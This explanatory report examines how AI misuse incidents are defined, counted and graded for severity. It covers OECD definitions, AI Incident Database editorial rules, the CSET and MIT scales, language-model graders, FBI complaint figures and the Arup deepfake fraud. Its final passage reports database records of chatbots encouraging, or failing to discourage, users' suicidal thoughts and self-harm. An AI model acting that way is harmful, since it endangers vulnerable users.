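# Grading the severity of reported AI misuse incidents

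## Incidents, harm and the difference AI made

AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause or assist harm, whether or not the system worked as its makers intended. Criminals have used AI to clone voices for fraud, make fake sexual images for blackmail and write code for breaking into computer networks. Victims, AI companies that catch offenders on their own services, security firms, think tanks and newspapers report such cases, and databases compile their reports. These sources grade the cases on different scales, or not at all. The reports still have practical uses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing repeats, finding new kinds of risk, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance. Governments also draw on the reports when considering new rules.

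An official may read that criminals used AI in an attack on a company and have to decide whether the case calls for a new rule. That claim combines four separate questions: whether the event happened as described, how bad it was, what the AI added to what the criminals could have done anyway, and how strong the evidence is for each answer.

Whether AI was used, how much harm occurred and how much AI contributed to it are separate questions, and the answer to one is a poor guide to the others. A bank may be able to prove exactly how much it lost while nobody knows whether the voice on the telephone was synthetic. A chatbot's logs may prove that a would-be hacker used it, even though the attack failed. AI may also have contributed almost nothing to a very large loss, which would give an official grounds for a rule about, say, bank transfers, but little reason for one about AI.

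### The OECD's definitions

For whether something happened and how bad it was, governments have a common starting vocabulary from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew it up with an expert group after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four kinds of harm:

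- injury to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

"Use" includes intentional misuse, and financial loss counts as harm to property, so an AI-assisted fraud qualifies.

A serious incident is defined the same way but requires more severe harm: a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. An event that has not caused harm but plausibly could is a hazard. It is a serious hazard if the potential harm would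 amount to a serious incident or a disaster.

Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define "serious", so the same fraud could be a serious incident in one country and an ordinary one in another. They list dimensions along which harm varies, including its type, its geographic scale, whether it recurs and whether it can be reversed. They also point out that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

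Perset and Aranda handle near misses less well. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if something outside the system had not stopped it, such as a bank clerk holding back a transfer that a cloned voice requested. They class near misses as hazards, alongside circumstances in which nobody has attempted anything yet. An official would want to separate the two, because in the clerk's case a criminal had already acted. From here on, "AI incident" therefore means an event in which an AI system played a meaningful part in actual or narrowly avoided harm, and "hazard" means a circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm that has not occurred. Anyone comparing totals from two databases has to check which convention each uses.

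The OECD has since built a reporting form on the 2024 definitions without changing them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. The severity options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, so a single list covers both whether harm happened and how bad it was. The options for the AI's role include direct cause, contributing factor and intentional misuse.

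The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a post presenting the framework, opens with a costly fraud on a woman by someone posing as the actor Brad Pitt. A submitter could use the form to record economic harm, intentional misuse and, optionally, the sum lost. The form has no field for whether the fraud would have worked without AI, using stolen photographs and messages written by a person, or for how sure the submitter is, though a free-text box could hold either.

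### A fraud worth $100,000

In a hypothetical case, a gang uses a voice-cloning tool to impersonate company directors and takes $100,000 in a month. An investigator who knows the gang's earlier work judges that it would probably have taken $80,000 with forged emails and ordinary phone calls instead.

The severity of this fraud is $100,000. Severity is how bad the harm was, by type, extent and reversibility, regardless of its cause, so the same loss would be just as severe if the gang had used no AI. The counterfactual is what would probably have happened if the AI system had not been available, given the gang's other tools. Here that is a loss of $80,000, so the difference AI made is $20,000.

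Uplift is the increase in the gang's speed, scale, skill or success over what those other tools would have given it. The extra $20,000 is 25 per cent of the $80,000 the gang would have taken with those tools, and 20 per cent of the $100,000 total loss. Both figures are correct, but a careless writer can swap them or, worse, attribute the entire $100,000 to AI. Money may also be the wrong measure. If cloning let two people do the work of six, the uplift was large even though the takings rose only modestly.

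Suppose the bank's fraud desk also stopped a $2 million transfer. The realised harm is still $100,000, but the potential harm, meaning what the same event could credibly have caused, is $2.1 million. A grade of "severe" is hard to interpret unless the grader notes which amount it refers to.

The $20,000 matters most to the official when the proposed rule is about AI. If the investigator is right, a rule that completely stopped the gang from using voice cloning would save its victims only $20,000, because the gang would go back to forged emails. A rule that made banks telephone a known number before releasing large payments might save most of the $100,000. The smaller sum still matters, because ten thousand gangs like this one would cause $200 million of extra loss.

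Whether there are ten thousand such gangs depends partly on exposure, the number of opportunities for a harm to occur. One successful fraud in 200 calls using a cloned voice suggests a different problem from one in 20 million, even if the victim loses the same amount. Incident counts can mislead when they don't account for exposure. According to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation on the OECD's monitoring system, the number of reported incidents is rising, but their share of all AI-related news events is stable. News events are only a rough proxy for use, but the stable share makes the rise look less like an increase in the danger of each use.

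Confidence is how well the evidence supports a grade, and it can differ sharply within one case. Bank records support the $100,000 loss, but the $80,000 is one person's judgement of what the loss would have been that month without AI. If a realistic range for that figure is $50,000 to $100,000, the difference AI made is between $0 and $50,000. A single "high confidence" rating for the whole case would fit the loss but overstate the evidence for AI's part in it.

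The difference AI made also depends on what one imagines removing. If the gang could have switched to a rival company's voice cloner, removing only the first product would not have prevented the loss, whereas removing all voice cloners might have saved the $20,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, allows for such substitutes by defining "marginal risk" as the extra risk from releasing a model beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Controlled experiments can narrow the range for some tasks, but an official reading about one fraud will rarely have a relevant one.

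### From the event to the official's desk

Someone first has to detect the harm and notice that AI was involved. The victim, a company or the police then decide how much to disclose. Journalists shorten the disclosure, database editors or their software sort the coverage into categories, and an official cites a number or a case. A grade can be lost or changed at each of these steps, even if no one lies.

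The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints labelled "AI Related", with losses of $893,346,472. That is about 4 per cent of all the losses the public reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. An appendix defines the label as covering complaints in which the information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence".

Someone who lost their savings to a sham fund advertising an "AI trading robot" would fit that definition even if the criminals had never used an AI tool, but a parent who wired money to a cloned voice without suspecting it would not. The label can therefore include cases that didn't involve AI and miss cases that did, and it doesn't show what AI added. It also doesn't isolate AI as the thing to regulate, because about $659 million of the same losses are also labeled "Cryptocurrency".

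The FBI sometimes describes a mere reference to AI in stronger terms. Its chapter heading is "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Used in Cybercrime", and it calls such references a "likely AI-nexus" in romance scams and "scams involving AI" in fraudulent business emails. The bureau also compares the $632 million of AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion of investment losses overall, and takes the gap to show that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap is not evidence for it, because it would look the same if most investment scammers used no AI.

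Two later press reports used phrases that do not match the definition in the appendix. *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), from the Californian television station KTVU, said that scammers had "cashed in" with the help of AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* said the money was lost "to AI-enabled fraud".

By the end of August, the figure for AI-enabled fraud was seven times larger, at $6.3 billion. It comes from an estimate of the "true" cost of online crime by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, which builds on FBI data and is summarised in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's total for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that it applied one multiplier for unreported losses to everything. If so, the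 $6.3 billion still rests on complaints in which somebody mentioned AI. The summary also says that AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI applies the AI label to complaints that already have a crime type, so these losses are already counted under other types. An official who cites the $6.3 billion as the cost of AI to fraud victims is treating an estimate of how bad the harm was as an estimate of what AI added, with no statement of confidence for either.

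Cases that enter a database from the news have other problems. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. When articles about an event are labelled differently, the event takes the most common label, so one that began as an incident becomes a hazard if the model labels two of its three articles as hazards. Another model writes the severity entry from three articles when the case is added. The system collects further coverage for only about four days, and later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a police correction issued a month later may never reach the original entry. The OECD does not independently verify the accuracy of the articles. The monitor also depends on what editors choose to cover, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards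 reported by the media* (2026) found that media attention moves between themes, with some getting comparatively less coverage over time.

### How much is known about misuse

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that harm from AI-generated content in scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". They conclude that data is also limited for most risks from AI. Most of the evidence on fake content comes from incident databases, and little comes from surveys of whole populations. People and institutions often don't report AI-driven fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm.

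Their treatment of cyberattacks is a good model of how to keep the official's questions separate. For each kind of attack, they record the observed trend, the evidence that attackers can and do use AI, and a separate judgement on whether AI contributed to the trend. They judge it very likely that AI contributed to the trends in phishing and deepfakes. Thefts of data and credentials have also increased, and there are signs that AI can meaningfully help the thieves, but they judge AI's contribution to that increase to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. They add that some of these attackers would be unlikely to act at all without AI, so it makes a large difference to those individuals but has a small effect on the total. Part of any increase may come from defenders getting better at detection.

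On this evidence, a single credible report is good reason to believe that a type of misuse occurs, but weak evidence of how common or harmful it is. Officials who act before better data arrives may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The wait could be long. The FBI did not record its AI label in 2023 or 2024, so even its count of complaints that mention AI has no earlier year for comparison.

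## How public incident databases classify misuse

Researchers who want a large set of cases usually turn to three public collections: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled all three and merged the duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor and 2,872 from the other two together. The gap is much wider for some subjects. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Much of that difference must come from how each database gathers and admits its cases.

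### How a case enters the AIID

Members of the public and specialists submit news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID). The second version of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the editors' current rules for handling these submissions, dated 1 October 2026. Editors file each document as a "report" and write a short account, called an "incident ID", of the event behind one or more reports. A second newspaper article, a lawsuit or a regulator's finding about the same event normally adds a report but no new incident.

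Before creating an incident ID, the editor works through five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Editors use a but-for test to decide whether AI helped to produce the harm. They ask whether this specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. If not, the case passes the test. The AI need not be the main cause, but it must have contributed to the event. If a company's AI programme leaks staff data because of ordinary weaknesses in access controls, editors exclude the case because AI was the programme's purpose but did not contribute to the leak.

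The AIID's harm threshold is low by design. An unjustified account suspension can qualify as an incident, and so can a court filing that was later corrected. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify, and neither does an ordinary outage, even if thousands of users complain. In a fraud, the incident can begin when someone uses the deceptive material on a target, before any money moves. If a bank clerk stops a transfer to a voice-cloning gang, the attempted fraud is therefore an incident in the AIID but a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

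For an event to count as near harm in the AI Incident Database (AIID), something outside the system has to prevent the harm. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, editors usually don't treat that as near harm. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's refusal to write a phishing email would normally not be recorded.

Misuse is not a separate kind of record. Atherton and McGregor offer misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways of looking at a case.

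A coordinated campaign can count as one incident if a source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. An event within the campaign can also have its own ID if it has details that users would want to look up separately, such as a date, victim or consequence. Editors then link the two records, but they are not supposed to create an ID for every post or payment.

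Under these rules, the number of incident IDs is a poor measure of the scale of misuse. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 IDs that the database added between May and July 2026. One concerns a resident of Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a caller with an AI-generated voice. Another concerns a platform reportedly used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. Each counts as one incident, but a campaign counts twice if one of its events also has its own ID.

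The guide's main principle is that the AIID records publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether each one is true, which is why so many of its titles contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". Editors state a violation as fact once a court or regulator has formally found one. If people dispute whether a video is synthetic, editors say who made the judgement, because a detection tool's output may not settle the matter. An entry is good evidence that somebody published a specific claim, but the claim's credibility depends on the attached reports, which may include a court judgment or, where nothing better exists, a single social media post.

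### Missing facts about cause and extent

The but-for test is hard to apply when facts about an incident are missing. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the more than 750 incidents then in the AIID and identified those that strained its editing methods. It separates facts that are unavailable to an outside editor, often because a company holds them, from facts that no one can obtain, for example because logs never captured what the system did or were destroyed. The number of people harmed can be unknown for either reason.

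Causation can also be impossible to establish, because the test depends on what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently. Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to stay missing even if the law requires companies to report incidents.

The extent of harm is also hard to establish when an episode has no clear beginning or end. A disinformation campaign may contain many separate harmful events, but journalists often cover it as one story and leave out the details a database editor would need to split it up. The study is qualitative, so it gives no figure for how many incidents have such gaps.

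In 2024 the AIID's core editing method did not explicitly address this uncertainty. The 2026 guide gives editors an optional notes field where they can record a dispute over whether AI was involved. Goals, Methods, and Failures, a taxonomy that researchers apply to AIID records, goes further by marking each suspected cause as known or potential. But it covered only 188 incidents at the time of the study, and because it analyses technical failures, it is of little use for classifying an incident in which a deepfake tool worked as intended.

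### The OECD's monitor and AIAAIC

The OECD's monitor classes each news event as an incident or a hazard and gives it descriptive labels. One entry, *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Disrupt Russian AI Infrastructure and Services* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and labels for the industries and people affected, the type of harm, the business function, and the system's task and level of autonomy.

The drones had damaged data centres belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte. The labels include economic harm, digital security and content generation, which is listed as the AI system's task. They do not distinguish this case, in which AI systems were damaged, from one in which an AI system caused the damage. The case would probably fail the AIID's but-for test, because the drones would have damaged the buildings whatever the computers inside were running.

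Anyone using the monitor to study misuse therefore has to filter its records first. Allmendinger and colleagues screened each record for whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed to it.

People curate AIAAIC's entries, as they do the AIID's, but its full name indicates a wider scope that includes controversies and automated systems as well as AI incidents. The entries resemble short news stories. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to classify 342 AIAAIC entries and 6,297 technical security advisories. Measurement was weaker for the AIAAIC entries because a news summary of a deepfake scandal usually gives much less detail about the mechanism than an engineer's note on a software flaw.

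### The early CSET scale

None of the fields that AIID editors complete is a grade of severity. The grades come from taxonomies that other researchers have applied to the records. An early one came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed the results. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines five levels:

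| Level | Harm that occurred or, above "negligible", nearly occurred |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easy to remedy |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties |
| Severe | A small number of people killed or gravely injured, or significant disruption of such interests or liberties on at least a regional or national scale |
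| Critical | Many people killed, or serious disruption of financial, property, social or political interests on a national or global scale |

The scale counts near harm, so it doesn't separate realised harm from potential harm. An event is "severe" whether it killed two people or almost did. Another field records whether harm occurred, but annotators often couldn't tell. Of 100 classified incidents, they marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. The scale also has no monetary thresholds, so annotators had to decide for themselves when a loss was "material".

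The intent field does not reliably identify misuse. "Deliberate or expected" means that the system acted roughly as at least one person responsible for it expected. That label would fit a fraudster's voice cloner, but also an employer's hiring software that rejected people as planned. Only four of the 100 incidents had this label, while 72 were labeled accidents.

A later framework, CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. Data on tangible harm is more consistent and less noisy. Misuse causes both kinds. Fraud leaves bank records, but much of the damage from a fake sexual image may go unrecorded, so the better-documented case is not necessarily the more severe one.

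### The MIT tracker's scale

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model instead of human annotators to rate the AIID's incidents on a different scale. The scale comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories derive from CSET's work. The tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

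MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, used the ten original categories in a survey of experts and published detailed definitions. In condensed form they are:

| Harm | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Substantial | 4 Severe | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | None or minor injuries | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 1–99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
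| Infrastructure | None or brief local disruption | Moderate to significant local disruption | Regional disruption, or failure of a critical service | Regional or national collapse | Continental or global collapse |
| Property | Under $10,000 | $10,000–$1M | $1M–$100M | $100M–$10B | $100B or more |
| Financial loss | Under $10,000 | $10,000–$1M | $1M–$100M | $100M–$10B | $100B or more |
| Environment | None, or minor and reversible | At least partly reversible | Long-term or ecosystem-level | Ecosystem collapse or irreversible habitat damage | Continental devastation or global collapse |
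| Toxic or malicious content | None to moderately offensive | Highly offensive, or misinformation harming thousands | Targeted harassment to incitement, affecting thousands | Large coordinated attacks to mass radicalisation | Societal breakdown or global loss of trust |
| Differential treatment | None to noticeable bias | Clear to systemic discrimination | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systemic oppression | Oppression on a global scale |
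| Human and civil rights | None to limited restrictions | Severe restrictions on thousands | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Complete abolition of rights |
| Democratic norms | None to minor violations | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Systematic voter suppression | Breakdown of institutions | Global democratic collapse |
| Privacy | None, or contained breach of basic data | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Up to 1 million people | Over 1 million people | Total surveillance state |

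The figures make this scale easier to apply than CSET's, but the bands are wide. A $1.1 million fraud and a $99 million fraud are both "substantial". Level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so losses in between have no level. The levels without figures overlap, and two careful people could easily disagree about whether discrimination is "systemic" or "widespread".

In the AI incident tracker that Mylius developed, one death and a $1 million loss both score 3 for severity. Mylius does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that a given level means the same thing across categories. But the tracker has a ready-made filter, built by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, for misuse by malicious actors that causes "severe or catastrophic harm". The filter uses each incident's highest score in any category, so anyone who uses it is comparing levels across categories.

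The bottom level includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question, because the model grades only what the AIID's reports contain. A 1 for financial loss can therefore mean that the victim lost nothing, lost less than $10,000, or lost an undisclosed sum.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors formed the largest group, with 567 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a score of 1.

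Ten incidents had a score of 5. The published definitions reserve that score for incidents that cost at least $100 billion or caused an economic collapse. Ten losses of that size would be surprising, so someone should check whether the scores reflect temporary falls in share prices or mistakes.

Each harm also has three scores, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. Giudici and colleagues used a summary measure that is higher when incidents are rated closer to the top of the scale. Financial harm scored 0.306 on the direct ratings, 0.276 on the indirect ones and 0.368 on the inferred ones. A writer could therefore make financial harm look worse by citing only the inferred ratings, even if they quoted them accurately.

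Giudici and colleagues then calculated how concentrated the ratings were in each category, and suggest that highly concentrated categories may deserve a closer look from officials setting priorities. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democratic harms scored highest on this index but had the lowest direct severity. The index is high when ratings cluster at any one level, and in these categories they clustered at level 1. Giudici and colleagues warn that the index does not measure absolute severity, but an official who read only the abstract could mistake these for the gravest harms.

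### National security ratings

The tracker assesses national security separately, using the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact Framework*, which grades the effect on the main target country and identifies other countries affected. According to a June 2025 update from the AI Incident Tracker (2025), the grades cover five areas: physical security and critical infrastructure; information warfare and intelligence; sovereignty and government functions; economic and technological security; and social stability and human rights.

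Three further ratings describe the threat. Novelty is how new the threat is, imminence is how soon it could take effect, and autonomy is how far the AI system acted without human control. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact* results, the large majority of incidents involve systems under human control, as one would expect of misuse.

None of the three shows uplift, which is how much AI adds to what an attacker can do. A new technique may work no better for an attacker than an old one. A system may also let one person do the work of ten even if that person controls it at every step. A high national security grade combined with "novel" and "immediate" therefore doesn't establish that AI made a large difference, although it sounds as if it does.

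### A language model as the grader

Mylius's tool calls a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns a type of risk. In the second, it rates severity from a structured list of those harms, without the commentary in the original reports, which had contributed to misclassifications. However, the second call can't rate a harm that the first one missed. The tool stores a short justification for every decision so that readers can trace a strange score.

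In early spot-checks of the AI Incident Tracker, about 20 per cent of incidents had severity scores one or two points away from a human's. That figure, from April 2025, is out of date because the tracker replaced its 0–10 scale with the five levels two months later and reclassified every incident.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful but very small test. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents on ten types of harm, producing 100 pairs of severity ratings. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. The researchers compared eight language models against that consensus.

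The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The two experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, and several of the models scored higher than that when compared with the consensus.

Experts can agree on most ratings and still have a low kappa. Suppose two experts each rate 10 of 100 possible harms as more than negligible, and only four harms are on both lists. They agree on 88 of the 100 ratings, yet kappa is about 0.33. But an official looking for serious harms would care about the 16 that at least one expert listed, and the experts agreed on only four of those.

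The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website describes the classifier's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. On this evidence that is a modest standard, and the comparison favours the models. The researchers compared the experts with each other before discussion, but compared the models with the consensus the experts reached afterwards. Discussion should remove some individual errors, which makes the consensus easier to match. A fairer benchmark would be how closely each expert's first ratings matched the consensus.

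Other small tests suggest that agreement between people is a low standard to measure a model against. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a language model and several people decided whether incidents matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles. Average kappa was 0.69 between the model and the people and 0.56 among the people, though there were only a handful of pairs to compare. Potential harm may be especially hard to judge. The human coders for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reached 0.73 on a related measure for the type of harm, but a kappa of only 0.58 when flagging worst cases.

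### Misuse in the study of 1,901 incidents

Models do much better when they only have to name the kind of harm. In a November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as the main coder and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a check. The main coder had to support every label with a quotation and an explanation, and its kappa against a human coder was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents. The labels covered the type of risk, who suffered the harm, where the harm arose and which organisation provided or deployed the system. They did not cover severity, so the high kappa is not evidence that models grade severity reliably.

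The study had no separate label for misuse, because it used the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, which spread misuse over several types. Fraud, scams and manipulation are one type, cyberattacks and weapons another, and disinformation and surveillance a third. In most of the fraud incidents, a third party or a user had misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, but the fraud category also includes incidents that did not involve misuse.

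The study also defines responsibility differently from the AIID, whose editors list anyone who intentionally used a system as its deployer, including criminals. For example, they list the hackers who exploited a Meta AI system as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues instead follow the EU's AI Act, under which a private user is not a deployer. They wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about the type of harm that later occurred, so they focused more on the organisation behind the system than on the person who abused it.

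That purpose also determined which incidents were kept. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no provider or deployer registered with the US securities regulator. The final 1,901 each involved a registered company that had filed both before and after the event. Fraud committed with an unidentified tool will often be excluded, so the remaining incidents are a poor sample of misuse in general.

### The Arup fraud

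In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call. The other people on the call looked and sounded like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said they were deepfakes. The police said the employee had doubted an earlier message about a secret transaction, but the call removed those doubts.

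The published definitions lead to the following grades, though a database's own annotators might differ on some of them:

| Scheme and field | Result for the Arup fraud |
|---|---|
| AIID, inclusion | Incident |
| AIID, deployer and harmed party | Scammers; Arup |
| AIID, description | The $25 million, as free text |
| OECD monitor, harm type | Economic or property |
| CSET, overall severity | Moderate |
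| CSET, total financial cost | About $25 million |
| CSET, near miss | Harm caused |
| CSET, intent | Deliberate or expected |
| MIT tracker, direct financial loss | 3, substantial |
| MIT risk type | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |

Only CSET's cost field and the AIID's free text record the actual sum. CSET's rating is "moderate" because the loss was material to a company but did not disrupt a region or country. With an MIT score of 3, the fraud does not appear on the tracker's ready-made list of severe misuse unless it scores higher in another category. Malicious content is the most likely category, but its levels describe offensive material, misinformation, harassment and incitement, none of which quite fits a private call staged to deceive one employee. If nobody had disclosed the sum, the fraud would have scored 1 for direct financial loss.

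The Arup fraud easily passes the AIID's but-for test, since the video call could not have happened without AI. But the test does not measure how much of the $25 million loss AI accounts for. If the gang would otherwise have got nothing from Arup, AI made a difference of $25 million. If it would otherwise have hired a good mimic to telephone the employee and got $24 million, AI made a difference of only $1 million. The fraud passes the test in both cases because it could not have happened in substantially the same way without AI, and every entry in the table stays the same.

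The employee's early doubts are some evidence that the video mattered a great deal. An AIID editor could mention those doubts in the description, but none of these schemes has a field for how much the gang would probably have stolen without the video. The MIT tracker rates confidence, but it gives one rating for the analysis of each incident, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page. For Arup, that rating would cover both the known loss and AI's unmeasured contribution to it.

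## What counts of reports can and cannot show

Officials are more likely to see AI misuse as a rising count of reports than as a single case. Any such count depends on how much people use AI, how often that use does harm, and how much of the harm people report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a 2026 paper by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, proposes a method that separates the amount of use from the rate of harm and gives no answer when the data are too poor.

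The same rise in reports can reflect different changes in harm. Suppose a tip line receives 1,000 reports of AI-assisted fraud in one year and 3,000 in the next, while use of the AI tools involved grows fivefold. If victims were equally likely to report in both years, total harm tripled but harm per use fell by 40 per cent. If a publicity campaign doubled the share of victims who report, total harm grew by only half and harm per use fell by 70 per cent. If victims became half as likely to report, total harm grew sixfold and harm per use rose by 20 per cent.

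Changes in reporting can greatly alter a count. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a non-profit organisation that Congress set up to collect tips about child sexual abuse and pass them to the police. Online platforms sent it 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Between those years, the REPORT Act made such reports compulsory. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the twelvefold rise to the new duty and treats the higher figure as a more realistic picture of a crime that platforms used to under-report.

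A much smaller shift in the share of victims who complain can also change the count substantially. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to about 73,000 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues cite research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggesting that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. A rise in that share to 7.3 per cent would account for the whole increase without any extra victims. There is no evidence that it did rise, but the complaints alone can't rule it out.

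### From a count to a trend

The framework starts with a question in a fixed form: how many harmful events occur in a given period among given subjects with a given opportunity for harm? For voice-cloning fraud, it might be "How many US adults who receive a call from a cloned voice lose money per calendar year?" An analyst who counted calls instead, or only people over 65, would get a different answer, and the fixed form shows which choice the analyst made.

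The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly.
2. The analyst combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey of how many people receive scam calls.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

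Mengesha and colleagues regard abstention as a finding because it shows where data are missing. The final result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

Comparing the growth in harm with the growth in exposure shows whether harm per exposure is rising or falling. The two trends together give one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
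|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate causes urgently, possibly regulate |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring, since safeguards may be working |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Possibly nothing further |

If reporting habits stayed constant, the tip line's 3,000 reports would fall under "mitigating". An official could easily take that label as reassurance even though three times as many people had lost money. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want analysts to present the underlying estimates with every label.

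They also attach a range to each of the four estimates, repeatedly draw random values from those ranges, and count how often each trajectory comes up. When the direction of either trend is in doubt, they shift weight to "unclassifiable". If each estimate in the tip-line example could be too high or too low by a factor of two, their formula gives about 41 per cent to "mitigating", 12 per cent to "escalating" and 47 per cent to "unclassifiable". Errors of that size are not unusual for crime data, and with them an apparent 40 per cent fall has about an even chance of being unclassifiable.

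The framework does not separately estimate how willing people are to report. It assumes that reporting biases stay roughly stable and so cancel out when the analyst compares two periods. A new law, a new form or one company's change of policy can make that assumption false.

### Records that stand for thousands of events

A few unusual records can also greatly change a total. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The search found two matches in 2024, with an assessed harm count of two, and 12 in 2025, with an assessed count of between 10,014 and 110,025.

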